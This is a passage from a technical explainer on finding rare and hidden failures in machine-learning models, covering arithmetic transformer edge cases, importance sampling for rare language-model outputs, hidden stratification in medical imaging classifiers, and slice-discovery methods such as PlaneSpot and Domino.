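| Largest possible carries ("hard carry") | 99.99% (13%) | 99.48% (0.57%) | 95.17% (0.011%) |
| Numbers that differ only in the last digit | 99.98% (0.9%) | 99.15% (0.009%) | 97.07% (0.00009%) |
| Total near a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% (0.5%) | 97.22% (0.5%) | 95.25% (0.5%) |

With two numbers, the network almost never failed on hard carries but got about 2% of the sums near a multiple of 1,000 wrong, roughly 200 times as often. This is probably because the second set contains far more potential cascades. In a hard-carry sum, most columns generate a carry themselves, so the network can usually compute each carry from the neighbouring column. But among all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 with a total between 998 and 1,002, 86% have both a tens column and a hundreds column that add up to 9, so the units column determines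 whether the total reaches 1,000. A tester who used only the hard-carry set would have concluded that the network handled carries reliably.

Accuracy fell in every row as the networks had more numbers to add. The hard-carry sums also became much rarer, but rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell on sums near a multiple of 1,000, which did not become rarer. These make up 0.5% of random sums however many numbers are added, because adding a random number from 0 to 999 makes every three-digit ending of the total equally likely.

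Adding four numbers is harder in general. The paper gives ordinary accuracy only as above 97%, so the four-number network's accuracy on hard carries could be anywhere from less than 2 points to nearly 5 points lower. The networks also sampled their output digits with some randomness by default, so they might have got some of the failed sums right on a second attempt.

Zhao and colleagues' sorting task provides a clearer case of a rare edge-case failure. They trained a network to sort lists of four numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 9,999, and it reached perfect accuracy on lists of that kind. But when each number in a list had a different length, as in 15, 4, 5303, 920, accuracy stayed below 10%. The probability that a random list has this form is

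$$24 \times 0.001 \times 0.009 \times 0.09 \times 0.9 \approx 0.0000175,$$

where 24 is the number of possible orders and the other factors are the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-digit numbers. A set of 100,000 training lists, the size that Zhao and colleagues used for sorting, would contain about two examples. A random test of 10,000 lists would probably contain none.

A network's accuracy on a type of input depends on more than how rare that input is. Lists of four-digit numbers that all share their first three digits are far rarer, at about one in a billion, yet the network put the last digits in the right order about 70% of the time. It may have learned something from random lists with just two close numbers, which are more common.

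Tests on a second sorting network, trained on a more balanced mix of lengths and close numbers, show the value of matched pairs. Some lists contained 6589 and 6682, whose order by second digit is the opposite of their order by last digit. Others contained 6582 and 6689, whose order is the same by either digit. The network combined pieces of two different numbers in 6.63% of its answers to the first kind of list and 3.61% of its answers to the second. Both pairs use the same digits, so the difference comes from their arrangement.

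### Recovering the natural error rate

A constructed test set over-represents hard inputs, so its raw error rate does not describe ordinary use. Suppose a tester runs 5,000 random five-digit sums and 5,000 constructed four-column cascades. The network gets 4,000 of the cascades wrong and everything else right, for a raw error rate of 40%. But cascades of this length make up only 0.000045 of natural sums, so they contribute 0.8 × 0.000045 = 0.000036 to the natural error rate, or 36 errors per million sums.

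The same correction works for any sampling scheme in which the tester knows the probabilities. If input $x$ has natural probability $p(x)$ and the tester draws it with probability $q(x)$, each wrong answer counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of an error:

$$\hat{E} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, \mathrm{wrong}(x_i),$$

where $\mathrm{wrong}(x_i)$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Statisticians call this importance sampling. In the example, each cascade is about 11,000 times as likely in the test as in nature, so a wrong answer on one counts as 0.00009 of an error. Every other sum is half as likely as in nature, so a wrong answer there counts as two errors.

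With these weights, a single failure on an ordinary sum would add 0.0002 to the estimate, more than five times as much as all 4,000 failures on cascades. By the rule of three, even if no ordinary sum fails, the error rate on ordinary sums could be as high as 3/5,000 = 0.0006, which is 17 times the estimate of 0.000036. Targeted sampling gives a precise error rate for the hard condition, but showing that the overall rate is low still takes a large sample of ordinary sums. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 random sums goes wrong, a tester needs about 30,000 ordinary sums without a failure.

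Reweighting also shows which weaknesses matter most to an ordinary user. Zhao and colleagues' four-number network was almost equally accurate on hard carries and on sums near a multiple of 1,000. If both sets are fair samples, hard carries cause about 5 wrong answers per million random sums, while sums near a multiple of 1,000 cause about 240 because they are much more common.

The method depends on knowing $p(x)$. This is easy to calculate for random digits, but nobody knows the probability of each question that users might send to a language model. A tester can instead estimate, from a log of real questions, the share that meet the hard condition, and multiply it by the error rate on constructed examples.

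### Estimating rare events without a recipe

A tester can construct a cascade using the rules of arithmetic, but often the tester knows only which output to worry about and not which inputs produce it. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem at ARC in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate the probability that a small language model, given a random string of tokens such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish word fragments, would rank a chosen token first as the next token.

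Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of input, and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always find nothing. To obtain reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion output would appear only about four times in that many inputs, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are rough.

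Two of the methods used importance sampling. The first treated each position separately and made tokens more likely if they tended to push the model towards the target. The second changed one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that favoured the target, which let it find combinations of tokens that work together. Both reweighted their results with the formula above. The first was more accurate on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations.

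These methods give an estimate of zero unless they find at least one input that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) does not need to find one. It runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs, records the internal activity just before each output, and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial records, and counts how many would produce the target. The estimate is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

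Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat{p}$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1,$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. On this score, both importance sampling methods did better than QLD. A fourth method, which assumed that the gap between the target's score and the top score followed a normal distribution, was barely better than giving the same constant for every token.

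That ranking depended on a fitted formula that Wu and Hilton used to adjust each method's estimates, because the score is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. They repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using a score that stays finite at zero. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest outputs. QLD did not, but it tended to overestimate, most of all for these outputs.

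Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that reaches a rare event in stages. This helps because the probability of each stage is easier to measure than that of the whole event. For example, a four-column cascade has a probability of 0.000045, which is the product of one factor of 0.45 and four of 0.1, each easy to measure separately. The method starts with a population of simulated internal states and keeps those closest to producing the target. It then makes varied copies of them and repeats the selection until some reach the target. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each stage. The simulated states come from a fitted distribution, and when its tails don't match those of the real model, the estimate can be far too low, as happened most visibly with hexadecimal inputs.

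When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because its estimates tended to be too high. A tester who wants to avoid missing a dangerous failure might therefore reasonably prefer QLD.

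These methods all estimate the probability of a specified output, but whether an answer to a sum is wrong also depends on the input. For addition, a tester could combine the network with a program that checks its answers, and treat "the checker reports an error" as the rare output. Wu and Hilton suggest something similar for buggy code, with a second language model as the checker. The estimate would then also include the checker's mistakes.

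Jones and colleagues (2025) instead forecast rare behaviour from a small sample. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the method starts with the probability, over many answers, that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the risk grows from a small evaluation to large-scale use. This works only if some queries in the sample come closer to failure than others. The answers of ARC's 10-parameter network would not show which queries are close to failure, because its errors begin abruptly once the two numbers are nearly equal.

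### Conditions nobody thought of

Targeted sampling finds failures only under conditions that someone has thought of. Quirke and Barez identified cascades by analysing the network's algorithm. Quirke and colleagues noticed the wrong sign on zero among the failures of their early networks. If nothing in the task, the network's internals or its past errors suggests a weakness, it will still appear in tests only at its natural frequency. Methods that search for conditions nobody has named can help, but they need some failures to work from.

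A condition can also be too broad to reveal a rare failure. Quirke and Barez report the final training loss separately for three types of sum. The type that includes cascades had the lowest loss, below 0.001, even though the network failed on cascades. Most sums of that type involve a carry that passes through only one column, which the network handled well. They warn that loss figures at this level of detail are not very informative.

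A large random test is the only safeguard that does not depend on someone anticipating the failure. If a model gets a million random sums right, its total failure rate, including failures nobody has thought of, is probably no more than about 3 per million. At that rate, a system that does a billion sums could still make 3,000 errors. The limit also applies only if the inputs keep the same mix as in the test. Random six-digit problems subtract a number from itself about once in a million, but software that checks whether two account balances match does so routinely.

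## Weak subgroups that the average conceals

A test set can contain thousands of members of a weak group without revealing the weakness if nobody has recorded which inputs belong to the group. A program can find every cascade in a list of sums, but someone has to look at an X-ray to see whether it shows a subtle fracture. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term hidden stratification for the presence of unrecognised subsets in the data that affect a model's performance and, in medicine, what happens to patients.

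They trace the problem to coarse labels. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers both solid and subsolid tumours, some near the centre of the lung and others near its edge. A test that uses only this label cannot show that a model misses one of these kinds.

### Chest X-rays with and without a drain

A pneumothorax is air trapped between a lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. The public dataset CXR14 has 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions but none for drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used an existing classifier for this dataset, and a radiologist marked which test images showed a drain.

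Oakden-Rayner and colleagues scored the classifier by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected the easier group. Patients with a drain were already being treated, so detecting their pneumothorax was less urgent than detecting an untreated one, which can be fatal. Across their datasets, the researchers found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

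Some of the gap between the AUCs of 0.94 and 0.77 could come from the comparison images, those without a pneumothorax, which probably differed between the two groups. If both groups had used the same comparison images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.906, rather than 0.87. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that 90% of the classifier's positive calls were right on images with a drain, compared with 60% on images without one. This percentage falls when a condition is rarer, even if the classifier is equally good at recognising it, and pneumothorax is presumably rarer among patients without drains.

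A chest drain is a spurious correlate because it often accompanies the diagnosis but is not part of the disease. The classifier may have learned to detect the tube instead of the trapped air. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had expected better results on cases with drains because these cases were more common, had a clearer visual sign and had more accurate labels. The scores do not separate these explanations. A more direct test would be to edit only the drain out of an image and see whether the classifier's score drops.

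### Labels, audits and clusters

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to measure hidden stratification. In one, schema completion, experts decide in advance which subgroups matter and label them in the test set, without relabelling the much larger training set. The researchers used it to test a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994. The classifier missed about 12 of 643 fractures (1.9%), including about 7 of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures therefore made up 13% of the cases but more than half of the misses. The classifier also missed 10% of the subtle fractures, but there were only 38 of these, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 25%. Schema completion takes a lot of expert time, and it finds only the subgroups that someone thought to label.

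In error auditing, a reviewer looks through the model's mistakes for a recurring pattern, then labels the suspected group and measures the model's performance on it. A radiologist discovered the chest drain problem this way, after noticing that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The measurement is essential because a common group can account for many of the mistakes even if its error rate is ordinary. A reviewer may overlook a group that is rare or has no obvious visual sign.

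The third approach, algorithmic measurement, uses a program to search for groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered images with the same label by the classifier's internal features, then compared error rates between clusters. For pneumothorax, 17% of images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On MURA, a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, the method failed to separate the known subgroups. Images with metal hardware made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

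*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a program could find larger accuracy gaps than the usual breakdown by recorded attributes such as age and sex. The researchers first created a hidden weakness by adding two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. In training, each mark appeared more often on images with the disease, so a classifier could use it as a shortcut. In the test, each mark was equally common with and without the disease. When only the lines were treated as known, a breakdown by the lines missed the larger gaps caused by the tag. The search program, which was given information about neither mark, found groups whose accuracies reflected those gaps.

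They then examined real data without added marks, training one classifier to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and another to detect malignant skin lesions. For each classifier, the program formed 15 groups using validation data and applied the same grouping to a separate test set. On the 22,281 chest X-rays in the test set, it consistently found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups had about 90%. Grouping the images by their recorded attributes revealed no group that weak. The groups averaged about 1,500 images, and at that size a gap of 30 points is far too large to be chance, although a very small group could vary more.

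The most extreme skin group had 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, and the classifier got only 5% of them right. It made about 700 errors, and at least 680 of these must have been benign lesions that it called malignant. The group makes up 1.1% of the 68,496 test images, so its errors add only about one percentage point to the overall error rate.

It's less clear that this group is a slice in the sense used here, because the program grouped images partly by the classifier's predictions. Malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, so a group of images that the classifier labels malignant will contain mostly errors, whatever the lesions look like. The discovered skin groups tended to share visible features such as colour and size. But when Bissoto and colleagues divided the images by those features alone, the large gaps did not appear, so the features do not yet explain the weakness.

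### Subsets on which better models do worse

Averages can also mislead researchers who compare many models. Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually also more accurate on new data, such as images from another hospital. Many researchers have taken this pattern, known as accuracy on the line, as evidence that harmful shortcuts are uncommon. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern often results from averaging over different kinds of new data.

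For example, suppose model A is 80% accurate at the original hospital and model B is 90% accurate. At a new hospital, B is less accurate than A on 30% of the images (60% against 70%) but more accurate on the rest (90% against 75%). B's overall accuracy there is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 90% = 81%, compared with 73.5% for A, so the averages conceal the subgroup on which B is worse.

Salaudeen and colleagues' method, OODSelect, looks for such subsets in four steps:

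1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the original data, and measure each one's accuracy on original data kept out of training.
2. Record whether each model is right or wrong on every new example.
3. Choose a subset of $S$ new examples for which the correlation between the two accuracies, taken across models, is as low as possible. A correlation of 1 means that they rise together along a straight line, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises.
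4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in choosing the subset.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all, so the third step gives each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\left(a,\, a^{(s)}\right) + \lambda \Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2 .$$

Here $a$ is the list of the models' accuracies on the original data, after a standard transformation, and $a^{(s)}$ is the list of their accuracies on the weighted new examples. The second term keeps the total weight near $S$, and $\lambda$ controls how strictly it does so. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

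| Task on the new data | Examples | Largest subset with a reversed trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormal finding on chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours in tissue images, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumours in tissue images, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
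| Animals photographed by camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Some of the reversals were much stronger than −0.3, which is a weak correlation. For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the new images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. For the camera traps, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000. That subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the images left out looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

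Salaudeen and colleagues also tested whether they had merely collected difficult examples. The examples that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, and random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, so difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the reversed trends. The trends also stayed reversed when the models used to select examples and the models used to check the results had different architectures, though the correlations changed in strength.

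Mistakes in the training labels are another possible cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reproduced a reversed trend with handwritten digits whose colour was a clue to the correct answer. The reversal appeared when some training labels were wrong and the models had learned them. With clean labels, or when training stopped early, models that did better on the original data also did better on the new data.

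A reversed trend concerns how models rank, so it can occur without any of them having a high error rate. The MIT LIDS news article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* says the most accurate models were wrong on a large percentage of examples in the problem subsets, but the method does not require this. In the tumour datasets, every model did better than chance on the selected images.

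The subsets also have no stated property that a tester could use to decide whether a new image belongs. One category of lung-lining abnormality appeared in 68% of the selected chest X-rays and 61% of the full set, but that difference is too small to define the group. Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what the selected images had in common but got inconsistent descriptions, and they suggest that people may be unable to perceive some of the features involved. OODSelect therefore shows that an average hides poor performance on some images, but further work is needed to define that group in a way that testers can apply to new images.

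### Opposite flips that cancel

An average can also hide changes that belong to no identifiable subgroup. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight language models on questions from four benchmarks, putting about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question. Average accuracy usually changed little. The largest change on any benchmark was 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4. But some questions became much harder for a model and others became easier, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

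Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in a model's probability of answering question $i$ correctly when the extra text is added. The change in average accuracy, $\Delta$, is the mean of these values, while the instability, $I$, is the mean of their absolute values:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta_i, \qquad I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\Delta_i| .$$

Gains raise both $\Delta$ and $I$, while losses lower $\Delta$ and raise $I$. Over all questions, the losses therefore average $(I-\Delta)/2$ and the gains $(I+\Delta)/2$. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, GPT-4.1 had an average change of 0.0 points and an instability of 4.3, because gains and losses of a little over 2 points each cancelled out. On the tenth of questions where the extra text did the most harm, accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 points.

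Measuring this requires asking the same questions in both conditions. Each question also needs several runs per condition, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. If a model gets a question right half the time, a single run in each condition will give different results half the time, even if the extra text has no effect. With 20 runs per condition, the number Zhang and colleagues used, the measured accuracy on such a question would still differ between conditions by about 13 points on average through chance.

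Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing both "conditions" from the runs without extra text, then subtracted it. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, noise made up 2.2 of the 6.5 points of instability measured before the correction. Selecting the worst tenth also adds a bias, because questions with unlucky runs are more likely to be in it. To check for this, they used half of the runs to select the worst tenth and the other half to measure it. The drop was 23.5 points, so it was not an artefact of the selection.

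The affected questions were largely consistent within a model but differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the changes measured in two halves of a model's runs had an average correlation of 0.73, while the average correlation between models was 0.00. The lists of worst-affected questions for two models shared about 9% of their combined entries, compared with 5% for random lists. Ambiguous questions were no more affected than clear ones. A model's uncertainty about a question, judged by how often it was right without the extra text, correlated modestly with the size of the change (0.21) but not with its direction.

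The changes were repeatable for each model but scattered with respect to ambiguity, so a breakdown by ambiguity would have shown nothing. A list of one model's fragile questions would also have been of little use for another. The extra text always came before the question, so the experiment does not show whether the question's position matters.

Average accuracy did not always stay steady. It rose by 8.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and fell by 5.9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. In these tests, the models ran with step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting. When Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to reason before answering, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, so the effect is probably smaller, though still present, when models reason at length.

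### Harder inputs and matching on difficulty

A group can have a high error rate because its inputs are harder, even if the model is as good as it could be. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups when the groups have different mixes of cases.

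Suppose a patient's records indicate either a 2% or a 50% risk of a disease and reveal nothing more about it. The best yes-or-no prediction is wrong for 2% of low-risk patients and half of high-risk patients. If 10% of one group and 50% of another are at high risk, the groups' error rates are 6.8% and 26%. Nobody could improve the predictions for the second group without better records.

Matching on difficulty tests this explanation by comparing inputs of equal difficulty inside and outside the slice. Let $d$ be a level of difficulty and $P(d \mid S)$ the share of the slice at that level. The matched gap is

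$$G = \sum_d P(d \mid S)\,\big(e_{S,d} - e_{\bar S,d}\big),$$

where $e_{S,d}$ and $e_{\bar S,d}$ are the error rates at that level inside and outside the slice. The rest of the original gap comes from the different mix of difficulty levels, as in the earlier split of a change in error rate into two sums.

For example, a classifier might miss 11% of fractures at one hospital and 5.6% elsewhere. This could happen because half of the fractures at this hospital are faint, compared with a fifth elsewhere, and the classifier misses 20% of faint fractures and 2% of clear ones everywhere. The matched gap is then zero. Alternatively, a fifth of the fractures could be faint everywhere, and the classifier could miss 2% of clear ones everywhere but 47% of faint ones at this hospital and 20% elsewhere. The matched gap is then 0.2 × 27 = 5.4 points, the whole of the original gap, and the higher miss rate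 on this hospital's faint fractures needs explaining.

Pfohl and colleagues make a similar comparison by reweighting the whole population to match the subgroup's mix of a chosen variable, then checking whether the model still performs differently on the subgroup. They warn that the result can mislead when the model is poor, because a poor model can perform equally badly on both groups. In the first hospital example, the zero gap shows that the hospital is not the problem, but the classifier still misses a fifth of faint fractures, and a better one might miss fewer.

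The measure of difficulty should come from outside the model. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) instead scores each image by how confusing it is to trained models. New datasets contained more images with high scores, which accounted for much of the drop in accuracy on them. But if every model trained on CXR14 relied on chest drains, a score based on those models would rate pneumothoraces without drains as difficult, and matching images on that score would hide the shared weakness. Having a radiologist rate how visible the trapped air is, without seeing any model's output, would avoid this. In the second-largest task, the margin serves the same purpose.

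In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used ordinary hospital data to train a classifier to separate normal patches of mammograms from patches that a radiologist had marked as suspicious. It was 92.6% accurate on 13,390 test patches, but only 82.6% on those with architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. Race, age, breast density and the type of finding are related, so the researchers used a single regression to estimate the effect of each with the others held constant.

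Most differences by race and age were not statistically significant in this analysis, though they had been in separate tests of each attribute. This is weak evidence that the other attributes explained the differences, because the separate tests treated repeated resamplings of the same data as independent observations, which can make a trivial difference look significant.

The results for distortion are more convincing. The classifier missed 19% of suspicious patches with distortion and about 6.5% of those without it, an odds ratio of about 3.4. Adjusting for the other recorded attributes reduced the odds ratio to 2.6 (95% interval 1.8 to 3.6), so those attributes account for only part of the gap. Dense breast tissue also remained associated with false alarms after adjustment. But distortion may be harder to see, and the regression had no direct measure of how hard each patch was to read.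 Radiologists' miss rates on the same patches would help to test this.

### Noisier labels

Matching on difficulty does not remove errors in the labels. On MURA, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 on degenerative joint disease. A radiologist who reviewed the dataset's labels found that only 60% of the degenerative cases were labelled abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave minor findings out of their reports, which makes the labels for those findings less reliable.

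The low score could therefore reflect a real weakness learned from wrong training labels, an apparent weakness created by wrong test labels, or the difficulty of a disease that is subtle on an X-ray. To separate these possibilities, an expert can relabel a random sample of test images from inside and outside the slice without seeing the classifier's answers. If the gap disappears under the new labels, the old test labels caused it. If it remains, the tester can compare relabelled images of similar difficulty from inside and outside the slice.

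When only an estimate of the label error rate is available, a tester can work backwards from the earlier formula for wrong labels. With a measured error rate $m$, this gives

$$e = \frac{m-q}{1-2q}.$$

With $m$ = 20% and $q$ = 15%, the true error rate is about 7%. The formula assumes independent label errors, so it underestimates the error rate of a model that learned the same omissions from its training labels.

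## Searching for unknown weak subgroups and confirming them

Slice-discovery algorithms look for weak groups that nobody has named yet, whereas matching on difficulty and relabelling both start from a named group, such as fractures from one hospital. A slice-discovery algorithm takes a trained model and a set of labelled inputs (the discovery set) and returns groups of inputs on which the model makes many errors. A person then tries to describe each group in words. The description is only a hypothesis about where the model is weak, because the algorithm may have picked the inputs partly because the model got them wrong.

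### How PlaneSpot works

Plumb and colleagues designed PlaneSpot for image classifiers. It handles one class at a time, such as all the test images that show a zebra, in five steps:

1. Run each image through the classifier and record the activity of its last hidden layer, a long list of numbers that the classifier computes just before its answer. Images that the classifier treats alike have similar lists.
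2. Compress each list to two numbers, so that every image becomes a point on a flat map. PlaneSpot does this with scvis, a method that biologists use to tell cell types apart, and rescales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1.
3. Add the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, multiplied by a weight that sets how much it counts.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the points as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and treat each cloud as a slice. A statistical criterion that penalises extra clouds determines their number.
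5. Rank the slices by their error rate times their number of errors.

A slice with $m$ errors among $n$ images therefore scores $m^2/n$. A slice with 60 errors in 200 images scores 18, one with 16 errors in 20 images scores 12.8, and one with 100 errors in 1,000 images scores 10. The ranking favours slices that are both weak and large.

Domino (2022) represents images using CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions. It therefore groups images by features that CLIP picks up, whether or not the tested classifier distinguishes them. Domino compresses each image to 128 numbers instead of two. Its mixture model also uses the true labels and the classifier's predictions, and Domino ranks slices by how far the predictions differ from the labels.

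### Slices chosen for their errors

Adding confidence as a third coordinate helps PlaneSpot find errors, but it can also make a slice unrepresentative. Two similar photographs of zebras may be close together on the map even though the classifier gets one right with high confidence and the other wrong. The confidence coordinate separates them, so a slice can include the failures and leave out similar successes.

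This can produce the false alarm in Plumb and colleagues' example, where a classifier that is right on 90% of zebras with people seems to fail on all of them. Someone who looks through the slice will see that every photograph shows a zebra with people, and may conclude that the classifier cannot handle such photographs. But the classifier would get about 90% of new photographs of this kind right. If it is also 90% accurate on other zebras, it has no weakness here.

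Searching through many groups will also turn up some that look weak by chance, even if the algorithm doesn't use errors to form them. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of images wrong, its errors are scattered at random, and a tester examines 1,000 groups of 20 images. The chance of six or more errors in a group is 1.1%, so about 11 groups will have an error rate of at least 30%.

A confirmation set can reveal that these results were luck. If the tester draws 20 new images for each of the 11 groups, the chance that any group reaches six errors again is only about 12%. A group with a true error rate of 40% would reach six errors 87% of the time.

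Fresh data do not help if the tester sorts them with the same algorithm, because PlaneSpot's confidence coordinate would again concentrate the failures in the bad cluster, and accuracy there would again look close to zero. The tester must use a description of the cluster to decide which new images belong to it, without seeing the classifier's predictions.

### Tests with planted weaknesses

Measuring how often an algorithm finds a model's weaknesses requires knowing what those weaknesses are, so Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck. It generates simple artificial images of squares, circles, text and other shapes in varying sizes, colours and textures. They made 100 configurations, each with its own kind of image and its own classifier trained to detect squares. They planted one to three blind spots in each classifier by mislabelling chosen training images. Each blind spot was a combination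 of five to seven features, such as a large blue square with a striped circle on a grey background. Because they knew every feature that could vary, they could check that the classifiers had no other weak groups.

Each algorithm could return up to ten slices. A slice matched a blind spot if at least 80% of the slice's images belonged to that blind spot. The algorithm had found a blind spot if the matching slices together covered at least 80% of it. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots found. The false discovery rate is the share of top-ranked slices that matched no blind spot, counting only configurations in which the algorithm found at least one blind spot.

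Plumb and colleagues then planted blind spots in classifiers of real photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They lowered both 80% thresholds to 50% because the task was harder. The table also includes two older algorithms, Spotlight and Barlow. Spotlight looks for dense regions of high error in the classifier's own representation, and Barlow fits a decision tree to features from a second model.

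| Algorithm | Discovery rate, artificial images | False discovery rate, artificial images | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Even the best algorithm missed about half of the blind spots in photographs, despite the looser thresholds. The false discovery rate for photographs cannot be calculated, because those classifiers probably had natural weaknesses that nobody had listed.

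All the algorithms did worse when a classifier had more blind spots, often because they merged several into one slice. They were also less likely to find blind spots that depended on whether the square was above the middle of the image. Such algorithms are therefore a poor way to look for position effects.

The ranking of the algorithms depends on the benchmark. Yu and colleagues compared them on dcbench, a benchmark published with Domino. They measured what share of the ten top-ranked images in a discovered slice belonged to the known weak slice. PlaneSpot scored 18% to 29% across the benchmark's three types of weakness, below both Spotlight (29% to 43%) and Domino (36% to 53%). Yu and colleagues' own algorithm scored 47% to 61%. In both comparisons the researchers' own algorithm came first, so neither is enough to establish which is best.

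SpotCheck also makes the task easier because its classifiers got nearly every image in a blind spot wrong. A slice made only of failures was therefore still a fair sample of the blind spot. In natural weak subgroups, a model often gets only some of the examples wrong, so a slice made only of failures can badly overstate the subgroup's error rate.

### Whether people reach the right hypothesis

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested the step of turning a slice into a description, using a model with no planted weaknesses. They trained a network to detect objects in COCO photographs and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They took 40 slices from the two algorithms and, for comparison, made 20 more by randomly sampling photographs in which the network had missed the object.

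Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices, with up to 20 photographs from each. For every slice, they described a group on which they thought the network did badly and marked the photographs that fitted the description. This gave 180 hypotheses, with three students describing each slice.

To test a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to search for photographs that matched the description, checked them by hand and kept up to 40. They found the required minimum of 15 matching photographs for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of the same object.

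| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Given the 35% for random errors, simply reading through a model's mistakes seems a reasonable start. But about half of the hypotheses from PlaneSpot slices, and more than a quarter of those from Domino slices, would have led a developer to pursue a weakness that was absent or smaller than 20 points.

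Slices that looked coherent were no more likely to lead to correct hypotheses. Of the hypotheses from the two algorithms, 61% were correct overall, and 60% were correct among those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to selection, because an algorithm that searches for errors can return a coherent set of failures from a group that the network usually handles well.

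The three students often disagreed about what a slice showed. They all gave the same description for only a quarter of the 40 slices, and each gave a different one for 30%. A description therefore depends partly on who writes it, which is another reason to test it.

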